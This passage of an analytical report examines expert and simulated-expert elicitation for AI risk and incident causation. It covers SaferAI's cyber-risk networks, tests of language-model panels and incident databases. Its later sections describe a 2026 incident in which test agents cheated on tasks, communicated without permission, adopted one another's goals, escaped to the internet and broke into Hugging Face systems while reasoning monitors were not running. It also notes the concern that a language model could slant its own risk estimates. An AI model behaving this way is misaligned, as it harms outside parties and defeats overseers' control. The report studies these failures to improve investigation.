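Surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence about how company staff differ from other experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals, of whom 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked on AI safety. Most safety researchers wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry had more varied preferences. This suggests that the groups have different interests or values, but the finding concerns their preferences rather than their probabilities. The industry group had fewer than 20 people, and the question about occupation did not separate those at leading developers from other engineers.

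*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that larger surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. The forecasts also seem to move together. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, that date had moved to 2047, which suggests that many of the respondents were reacting to the same news.

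No survey seems to compare staff from several developers, company by company, with outside experts on the causes of AI incidents. An organiser would therefore have to give both groups the same seed questions to measure any difference.

According to the review, experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, but narrower forecasts about AI are easier to score. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. One outcome can't show which experts are well calibrated, but a few dozen such questions could show whether company staff and outsiders make different mistakes. Some of the questions would have to be about accidents, since someone who predicts AI's successes well may still be reluctant to predict its failures.

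## Elicitation studies on AI risk, with human and simulated experts

Researchers have begun to use expert panels to quantify AI risk, mostly for cyberattacks. The panels estimate how much AI helps criminals and spies, so they deal with people misusing a system that works, while A, B and C are trying to explain a system that failed. The studies are still useful to A, B and C because the panels face the same shortage of data and also have to judge systems that keep changing.

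### One probability and two groups

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The researchers wanted to turn the results of an AI test into a probability of harm. The test, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles and records how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. Experts assumed that a given puzzle was the hardest that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malicious software with the model's help. The organisers gave them a starting figure of 25%, which was professional forecasters' estimate of the group's chance of success without a language model.

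Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the organisers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five puzzles. They gave an estimate, discussed it within their group and gave a second one. Overall, they thought the language models of early 2025 would raise the probability to 30–35%, and a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

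The second range is wide because the groups disagreed. These are the average answers for the first four puzzles, calculated from the published estimates.

| Fastest human team's time | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30%, 28% | 42%, 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43%, 42% | 27%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |

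For the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of Group A gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two remaining members of Group B each gave 33%. The average of all five is 48%, which was no member's estimate. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups from 18 points to 25. The panel's estimates were therefore closer to those of two independent experts than of five.

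Both groups had sensible reasons. Group A thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a language model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. The groups disagree about what a puzzle score implies outside the test, not about how capable the language model is, so another set of puzzles would not settle the disagreement.

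The disagreement also affects blame. Suppose a group with this language model succeeds, and access to it never makes success less likely. The probability of necessity is then the chance that the group would have failed without the model. It is (0.58 − 0.25) / 0.58, or about 0.57, using Group A's average, and 0.24 using Group B's. Under the "more probable than not" test, the language model would be responsible by Group A's estimate but not by Group B's.

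All the groups' averages were above the 25% starting figure, and they mostly rose with difficulty, as one would hope. But this pattern is weaker evidence than the similar agreement among the pig experts, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty and some participants said they felt pushed to raise their answer each time. The experts also kept asking whether the language model solved the puzzle once or reliably, how well defended the target was, and how long the criminals had. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with different assumptions, so part of the spread is not real disagreement.

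### Nine networks and one human panel

SaferAI published a much larger study in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine Bayesian networks, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. Each network calculates the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

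number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is also a product, with one term for each step that the attacker has to complete.

The team first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using published reports and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each network. A companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues' (2025) *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes a small test of this review process. The team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one reviewer was about to check and made up reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors are probably easier to notice than honest mistakes that look plausible.

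To estimate how AI would change each factor, the team then tied it to a puzzle from Cybench or a task from BountyBench, a test that uses 40 real software flaws. They had the resources for a human panel on only one network, which covered ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The panel followed the IDEA protocol, with a discussion led by experienced forecasters between two rounds of private estimates. The network had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave about 50 estimates per round. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, which made about 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. The organisers had reduced the work by leaving out any probability that was at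 least 85% without AI, since AI could hardly raise it. Even so, they say a single network can take experts up to a month of part-time work. This would be a serious problem for an incident model, which would need equally busy people.

### From four numbers to a simulation

The simulation needs a whole distribution for each factor, so a program fits one to each expert's answers. For probabilities, it fits a beta distribution, as InterBeta does. It treats the best guess as the distribution's peak, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the value they think most likely, not their average.

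For example, suppose A's best guess for a system with R only is 0.30, and A is 80% confident that the truth lies between 0.15 and 0.50. A beta curve with α = 4 and β = 8 fits well, since it peaks at 0.30 and puts 82% of the probability between A's two limits. Its mean is 0.33, higher than the best guess, because A's range extends further above that guess than below it.

A number of attackers or a sum of money can be larger than 1, so the program stretches the beta curve to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. This is called a PERT distribution. If its peak is at m, its mean is

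(a + 4m + b) / 6

The program chooses a and b to match the expert's range and confidence. If the best guess is 100 attackers and the fitted curve runs from 20 to 400, the mean is 137. A higher upper limit can therefore raise the expected damage considerably, even if the best guess stays the same.

The simulation then draws random values from these curves thousands of times and multiplies them. In each run it picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert, because an expert who thinks AI helps attackers a lot will probably give high answers throughout. Suppose one expert expects 200 attacks with a 0.20 chance of success each, and another expects 50 attacks with a 0.05 chance. The first expects 40 successes and the second 2.5, for an average of 21. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, half of the runs would combine one expert's high number with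 the other's low one. The average would fall to 16, and the results would understate the uncertainty.

Sampling this way is equivalent to a linear pool of the experts' joint distributions with equal weights rather than performance weights, so it avoids the problem with averaging A's and B's tables entry by entry.

### What the panel's answers looked like

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. They calculated the correlation between range width and this distance for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were evidently much more willing than others to treat being an outlier as a reason for doubt.

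A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident, since the group may be wrong and the expert right. A high correlation can partly reflect the units, because questions with large answers tend to produce both wide ranges and large distances. Seed questions would have been a better test, but nobody knows the true effect of an AI system on the number of attackers.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities did not, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. This suggests a small advantage for incident models, which consist almost entirely of probabilities. However, two experts can differ by a factor of 100 about a rare event and still be close on the scale from 0 to 1.

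A few answers were odd. One expert gave the same number at every level of AI ability. Another gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the figure, but the expert may instead have misread the question. A later study found a misreading that would produce almost exactly this error.

### Why these networks cannot find a root cause

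Murray and colleagues designed their nine Bayesian networks only to estimate how likely the whole attack is to succeed. A Bayesian network can normally also give the probability of one step given that another succeeded, but they state that theirs "cannot be used for arbitrary inference" of this kind.

The limitation comes from the questions the experts answered. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they gave the probability that each step would succeed, assuming the previous one had. They weren't asked what happens after a failure, because a failed step ends the attack.

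In the running example, this method would need three numbers from each expert: the probability of R, the probability of G given R, and the probability of an incident given both. The product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.064 for A and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.064 for B. A and B would appear to agree, and the interviewer would never ask about the two rows of the table where they differ.

The root-cause query would also have a trivial answer. If every step in the network is necessary for the harm, then every step occurred in any incident, so the probability of each cause given the incident is 1. To decide whether to blame R or G, an investigator needs the probability of an incident without R and the probability of one without G, and the experts have never given either.

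Steps that can succeed in more than one way are a partial exception. The networks join these alternatives with an OR. If one route works with probability 0.3 and another, independently, with probability 0.2, the step succeeds with probability 0.44. Given that it succeeded, the probability that the first route worked is 0.3 / 0.44, or 0.68. But the companion paper sets the leak, the probability that some unlisted route works, to zero for simplicity, so the network assumes that the attacker used a listed route. With a leak of 0.1, the 0.68 would fall to 0.60, and there would be an 11% chance that neither listed route had worked. Leaving out the leak makes a forecast's total somewhat too low and prevents an investigation from concluding that the attacker used an unlisted route.

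SaferAI's networks are meant for forecasting, which needs far fewer numbers than an investigation, so none of this is a criticism of them for that use. But turning them into incident models would take more than renaming the variables.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. AI companies have published policies that say when they will add safeguards, but most rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and the group found very few numbers in them. One company mentions a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI draft used a doubling of productivity, but OpenAI later removed it. The policies also tend to treat a threshold as either crossed or not, whereas a network could give the probability that a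 system has crossed it.

Jackson and colleagues propose breaking each threshold into measurable variables, including the strength of defences, and connecting them in a network with full conditional probability tables. Evidence about any variable would then update the probabilities of all the others. This network could be used for root-cause queries, unlike SaferAI's, but someone would have to fill in the tables. The paper is a plan for building such networks, with fraudulent emails as its example.

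It suggests a simple way to combine experts' probabilities with data. The modeller treats an expert's probability as a certain number of imaginary cases and adds real cases as they arrive. Suppose A's probability of 0.30 for a system with R only counts as ten imaginary systems, three of which had incidents. If investigators then find two incidents among 20 real systems of this kind, the new estimate is (3 + 2) / (10 + 20), or 0.17. If A's probability had counted as 100 imaginary systems, the estimate would be 32 / 120, or 0.27.

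The choice of weight matters a great deal when there are few incidents. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing it on how confident the expert is, but this seems risky. In the panels that Cooke and others have scored, many confident experts gave ranges that missed the true value far too often, so this rule could give the most influence to the least reliable experts. Adding the weights of several experts who have seen the same cases would also count those cases more than once. It would be safer to set the weights from seed questions, or to keep them low.

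Expert probabilities can also be used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not give cybercriminals much help. The conclusion depended on all seven components of that part, so being 95% confident in it would require being 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Adding the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences gives the same requirement, because 7 × 0.7% is about 5%.

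Few experts could reliably tell 99.3% from 98%, but if the right figure for each of the seven components is 98%, confidence in the conclusion is only 87%. Checking a claim of 99.3% would also take hundreds of seed questions, because an expert who is rightly that confident should be wrong only about once in 140 questions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence this high would be very hard to justify, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. They note that an argument would be less fragile if several independent lines of support backed the same claim.

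To estimate confidence in each component, they proposed a Delphi study in which language models play all the experts. They argue that anyone could repeat such a study and read all the reasoning, which is rarely possible with human experts.

### Language models as experts

SaferAI needed simulated experts for a more practical reason. It had nine networks but enough human experts for only one. The team wrote profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. They prompted it to analyse the test task, propose a range, look for signs of over- or underconfidence and then give a final estimate. A second round made little difference, so the team used only one round. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

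On the ransomware network, where the team could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 50% too low, the expected total would be an eighth of what it should be. The human panel's answers implied a much larger increase in risk than the simulated panel's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

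The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This would be reassuring if they were independent, but all five were profiles of the same language model. Their estimates also sometimes fell when the AI became more capable, which makes no sense because they knew that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. The human answers implied steadily rising risk, but the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to keep their answers in order.

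The networks' estimates of expected damage were higher with the best AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, but lower in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts said that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the figures they started from, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example, a best guess of 100 attackers with a curve from 20 to 400 had a mean of 137. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 100 but narrows the curve to between 60 and 200, the mean falls to 110, and AI appears to have reduced the number of attackers by a fifth. If the same thing happened to all three quantities, the expected damage would fall by almost half.

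Anyone who compares a situation with and without some cause should therefore get both ranges from the same experts in the same way. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

SaferAI had run some other checks before relying on simulated experts. The experts' estimates rose with the difficulty of the test and changed sensibly with the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Estimates based on two tests of similar abilities were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These checks are useful minimum requirements, but a panel could meet them all and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

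### Tests of simulated panels

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether simulated experts are accurate on questions with known answers. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's study. Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for many AI systems, hid one score at a time, and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each playing five experts.

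| Benchmark | Average correlation, names hidden | Average correlation, everything shown | Average error, everything shown | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 | 5.7 to 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 | 4.5 to 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 | 4.9 to 5.6 points | 16.7 points |

The panels were much better than a simple average. The BountyBench correlations are for each task type separately; across all types together, the correlation was at least 0.95. The negative correlations have a harmless explanation. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining ones, so a panel given only those scores will tend to guess low when the hidden score is high.

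Most of the improvement came from telling the panel which AI systems the scores belonged to. Describing the benchmark made little difference. So the test mainly shows that language models can rank AI systems by strength and place a new one in the ranking. Judging how often a monitoring gap leads to an incident is a very different task, because there is no list of similar cases to compare it with. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

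Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. On SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points from those of Group A, the less cautious of the two human groups, and Claude Opus 4.1's were about 13 points away. The two human groups were about 17 points apart, so GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to Group A's than the other human group's were. The estimates from SaferAI's own simulated experts had been closer to those of the more cautious people. An organiser's choice of language model may therefore unknowingly favour one side of a dispute between experts.

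The third study estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. For 2300, the two language models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. As in the cybersecurity studies, the simulated and human panels agreed best when the answer was close to something already measured.

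The most useful result came from the repeat of SaferAI's ransomware panel, where both simulated panels gave ransom payments that were too low, even below the figure for a world without AI. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the simulated experts' reasoning. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about payments by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers moved to within 6% of the human median.

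This is the kind of mistake Renooij warned about, in which people lose track of what a number is conditional on. It may also explain why the human expert's estimate was three times too low, since $165,000 is 30% of $550,000, though that estimate may have been about something else. Either way, an organiser could use a simulated panel to test a questionnaire cheaply before any human expert sees it, even without trusting the panel's numbers.

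Extra profiles on the same language model add very little. In the first round, two profiles on one language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while one profile on two different language models differed by 4.8. After the profiles had seen a summary of one another's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. If the differences are a rough guide to the errors, the errors of two profiles on one language model have a correlation of about 0.8 before discussion, which makes five such profiles worth about 1.2 independent experts. Replacing all five specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the pilot's results by only 2 or 3 points. An organiser should therefore use several language models before adding more profiles, although models trained on much the same text will also share some errors.

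### Language models judging language models

One objection to asking language models about AI risk is that they would be judging systems much like themselves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues call this circularity in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. A language model may have the same blind spots as the system it's assessing. A more capable one might also realise what its answers are for and slant them. Tests on harmless questions wouldn't necessarily reveal either problem.

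The workshop paper replies that human experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are very scarce, so it would be a mistake to exclude simulated ones altogether. It recommends checking simulated experts against outside evidence and combining them with human experts. Lorenz and Fritz add that anyone can inspect their simulated panels' reasoning and rerun the panels with different evidence. That helped with the ransom question, where the mistake was unintentional. It would help less with a deliberately misleading answer, because the stated reasons could be misleading too.

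The objection is considerably stronger for incident models than for the cybersecurity studies, where a language model estimating how many criminals will use AI is mostly judging criminals. To estimate whether rewarded shortcuts caused an incident, a language model has to judge the sort of training that it went through itself, possibly at the same company. Its estimate could be biased, much like that of an employee with an interest in the answer. An organiser could test for this by asking language models from several developers the same seed questions and checking whether each is more lenient toward its own developer's systems. Comparing the models would not show whether all of them were too lenient toward AI in general, which only questions with known answers would reveal.

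The workshop's participants also doubted that officials would accept simulated estimates, even accurate ones. Human experts have a standing that language models lack.

### Validation and multiple models

Nobody has shown that any of these risk models gives the right probabilities. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the disasters that AI risk models describe have mostly not happened. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop didn't resolve this problem. Several of them built the networks from SaferAI and the threshold project, so their paper is not an outside review of either.

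The participants suggested some partial checks. One is to vary each input and see how much the result changes, since an error in a number that hardly affects the result matters little. Another is to see whether the same factors matter most when different experts supply the numbers. Both checks can show that a model is fragile, but passing them doesn't show that it is correct. The participants also favoured recording the assumption behind every number, so that someone could revise it when a new AI system or kind of attack made it out of date.

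There was more agreement that the field needs many models instead of one. Different questions need different structures, as SaferAI's networks illustrate. If models with different assumptions give similar results, that is also some reason to trust the results, though less if the models all use the same nine experts or the same language model.

Jackson and colleagues mention that weather forecasters average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers can also average their models, but they can't yet weight them by past accuracy because they have hardly any outcomes to score them against. The paper also suggests that models that disagree about the total risk can still be useful if they rank the possible remedies in the same order. That seems right, and the opposite case matters just as much. A and B agree about the total risk but disagree about what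 to fix.

The most promising suggestion is to test one part of a causal model at a time with a controlled trial. Researchers could give volunteers a safe version of a task, let some of them use a language model, and compare the success rates with the experts' estimates. Even a small trial could do much to settle the pilot's split over the fourth puzzle. If 30 teams had a language model of that ability, Group B would expect about ten of them to succeed and Group A about 17, a difference large enough that the trial would usually detect it. The volunteers might not resemble real criminals, and the result would apply only to AI that already exists, but the trial would provide evidence on a question that the experts disagreed about more after discussing it.

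## What AI incident records can supply and check

Public databases, company reports and the logs of failed systems contain some evidence about AI incidents. With good logs, an investigator can often establish that a cause was present. To learn how common that cause is, the investigator also needs records of systems that never had an incident. To learn how much it raises the risk, the investigator has to compare similar systems with and without it, ideally in an experiment. Experts have to judge whatever the records and comparisons can't establish.

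### Counting when the records contain only failures

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI. Because it contains only failures, it could help estimate P(R | I), the share of incidents in which training had rewarded shortcuts. But the experts' tables use P(I | R), the share of systems with such training that have an incident.

The database would be much more useful if it were paired with an estimate of how common rewarded shortcuts (R) are among all systems. Suppose investigators find R in 80% of incidents, and an audit finds it in 50% of all systems. The odds of R are then 4 to 1 among incidents and even overall, so by Bayes' rule an incident is four times as likely with R as without it. Experts would still have to estimate how often incidents happen. If 1% of systems have an incident, the probability of one is 0.016 with R and 0.004 without it. If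 10% do, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.04.

Selective reporting can distort this calculation. If companies report incidents half as often when their own training was at fault, R's share of reported incidents falls from 80% to 67%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2. Nothing in the database would reveal the error. Better automatic detection would help only partly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It also notes that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

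Databases and laws also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law on advanced AI counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A, B and C would have to choose one definition before giving probabilities, and they couldn't simply use counts made under another.

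The causal labels in these databases are too coarse for the running example. One widely used scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release. An incident that A blames on training and one that B blames on monitoring could get identical labels. Another scheme lists technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential", which is closer to the detail required for a network. The AI Incident Database hosts both schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied either to the whole collection.

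### Candidate causes and the logs behind them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more detailed scheme for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors come from the task and the agent's surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come just before the harm, so the scheme has the rough shape of a Bayesian network. Its factors might become variables like these.

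| Factor | Possible variable | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training and feedback | Training rewarded shortcuts | Training transcripts and their scores |
| System: standing instructions | The instructions omit what is off limits | The instructions in force at the time |
| System: surrounding software | The software hides error messages from the agent | Code and version history |
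| Context: task | Nobody can do the task as set | Results of earlier attempts |
| Context: tools | The agent has more access than it needs | List of tools and permissions |
| Context: information | A web page contains hostile instructions | Log of what the agent read |
| Cognitive error | The agent misunderstands the request | Log of its actions and written reasoning |

Someone with the right records could check most of these. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's written reasoning, because companies contribute voluntarily. The paper therefore separates what a report should contain from what developers should keep and show to investigators on request.

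A modeller would have to adapt the scheme in two places. Ezell and colleagues allow one factor to belong to two categories. For example, the rule that rewards an agent during training is part of the system and also defines the agent's task. This is harmless in a checklist, but in a network it could make one fact count as two pieces of evidence. Also, the categories describe the agent and its surroundings, so they have no obvious place for a gap in monitoring or a manager who ignores a warning. A modeller could borrow the separate levels for supervision and the organisation that aviation investigators use.

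Regulators have so far not specified how to analyze the causes of an AI incident. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and carry out a "root cause analysis", but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what information to use. A company could apparently comply by giving a plausible account of the causes without estimating any probabilities.

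### How far reviewers agree

Two people may read the same incident differently, even with good records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of this. The tracker uses language models to label reports from the AI Incident Database. To see how well people do, the team had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently label ten incidents using only the reports.

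The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The low agreement on severity is a problem for anyone who wants to define an incident as "serious harm", because two careful readers could disagree about whether an incident had happened. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, even with ten severity ratings each.

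All eight language models comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal labels, but the comparison favoured them. For the baseline, the team compared the reviewers with each other, but it compared the models with the consensus that the reviewers reached afterwards. Suppose two reviewers agree on 60% of labels and settle each disagreement by adopting one reviewer's choice. On average, each reviewer then matches the consensus on 80% of labels. A model that matches it on 70% would beat the 60% baseline but do worse than the average reviewer.

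Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications, without blaming individuals. Two clinicians independently classified five cases by what triggered the failure, how the AI went wrong, how this affected care and what should change. They agreed on all 20 classifications.

This is weak evidence that reviewers would agree about real incidents, because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors and the cases were illustrations with textbook errors, such as recommending an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with a blood thinner. The proposed intake form is more useful because it preserves the prompt, the output, the user's role and what a safe output would have been. Investigators can add the model's version and the logs. If logs are missing, the reviewers record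 that as a weakness that may need fixing.

Both studies asked reviewers to choose labels. A causal model also requires estimates of how much each cause mattered, and people who agree on every label could still disagree on those estimates, as A and B do when both causes are present.

### One incident in detail

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of behaviour that contributed:

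- The agents tried to cheat on their tasks. Such behaviour had sometimes earned rewards in training, and it became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.
- They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated when they should have been working alone. Serious cases of this had also increased during training.
- They adopted goals from one another, sometimes after recognising that an action was outside their task.

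OpenAI also blames missing safeguards, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It ran those monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests. It adds that staff had responded poorly to early warnings.

In the running example, training had rewarded shortcuts and monitoring had a gap, so the open question is whether the incident would have happened if one of these had been absent. If closing the gap never causes an incident, the probability that the gap was necessary for the incident is 0.25 under A's table, 0.875 under B's and 0.75 under C's.

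OpenAI's evidence gives B some support. Its monitoring system, run afterwards on the saved records, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI used the August version of the system, after improving its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to one of these tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. If monitors catch 95% of such cases and staff stop the test after half of the alerts, monitoring prevents only about 48% of incidents. The model should therefore have separate variables for the alert and the response.

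### A link that someone can count

The test consisted of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Someone building a network can turn these figures into a ratio in three steps.

1. Among the discussed tasks, the odds that a task was unsolved were 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13.3 to 1.
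2. Among all the tasks, the odds were 198 / 700, or about 0.28 to 1.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 47, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up for discussion as a solved one.

Since the 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. The calculation is the same as for incident databases, but here the overall odds are known exactly because the test has a complete list of tasks.

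The ratio limits the two probabilities but doesn't determine them. Even if agents discussed every unsolved task, they discussed only about 2% of the solved ones. An expert would therefore be wrong to think that agents discussed a tenth of the solved tasks, or that difficulty made little difference to whether they discussed a task. Experts could still disagree about whether agents discussed half of the unsolved tasks or nearly all of them.

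Replacing the unsolved tasks would not necessarily have made discussion 47 times rarer, because those tasks may differ from the others in ways that also encourage agents to look for outside help, such as the kind of software involved. Agents also influenced one another. One agent's request for help could draw in others with the same task, so the 198 tasks are not independent trials.

How long the agents worked also complicates the comparison. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. If it gave larger budgets to agents with harder tasks, the budget could explain part of the 47. But if agents worked longer because they couldn't finish, the extra time is part of how an unsolved task leads to discussion, and an analyst who adjusted for it would underestimate the total effect.

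"Never solved" also differs from "impossible". The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that were never solved. Models may have solved some of these in an unintended way, since OpenAI's version of the test checked the answer but not the method. Anyone building a network would need to specify whether its variable means "never solved" or "impossible to solve in the intended way".

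An experiment could separate the effect of a task's impossibility from that of other factors. Researchers could take tasks that models can solve, make a random half of them impossible and leave everything else unchanged. They would then run each task in a separate, secure environment with the same budget and count how often agents tried to communicate. This would estimate how impossibility affects an agent's first attempt to contact others, but not how it affects the spread of that behaviour through a group.

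OpenAI did run one comparison of this kind. It tested how often agents attack the surrounding computer systems, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the software and instructions it uses for the public ChatGPT. This is better evidence of cause than the 47, because OpenAI changed the conditions itself. But it changed the software and instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

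### An outside investigation and its limits

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also examined the incident, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR agreed that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

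METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary reason was that they were trying to look up solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. Hiding the solutions better would help prevent such attacks if the agents were looking for answers, but would help much less if they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

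The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the rules METR had proposed for such investigations. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. OpenAI gave METR generous access by past standards, but much less than it had proposed.

| What METR's proposal asks for | What METR had in the Hugging Face investigation |
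|---|---|
| Running every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Discussions with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data, and ideally retraining without parts of it | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

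Retraining would do the most to settle the dispute between A and B. Researchers would remove the training examples they suspect of rewarding shortcuts, train the model again and compare its behaviour with the original model's. With the monitoring gap still in place, A expects retraining to cut incidents from 40 per 100 systems to 5, while B expects a cut only to 30. A hundred test runs of each model would easily distinguish these predictions, provided that rewarded shortcuts affect a single run the way the experts think they affect a whole system.

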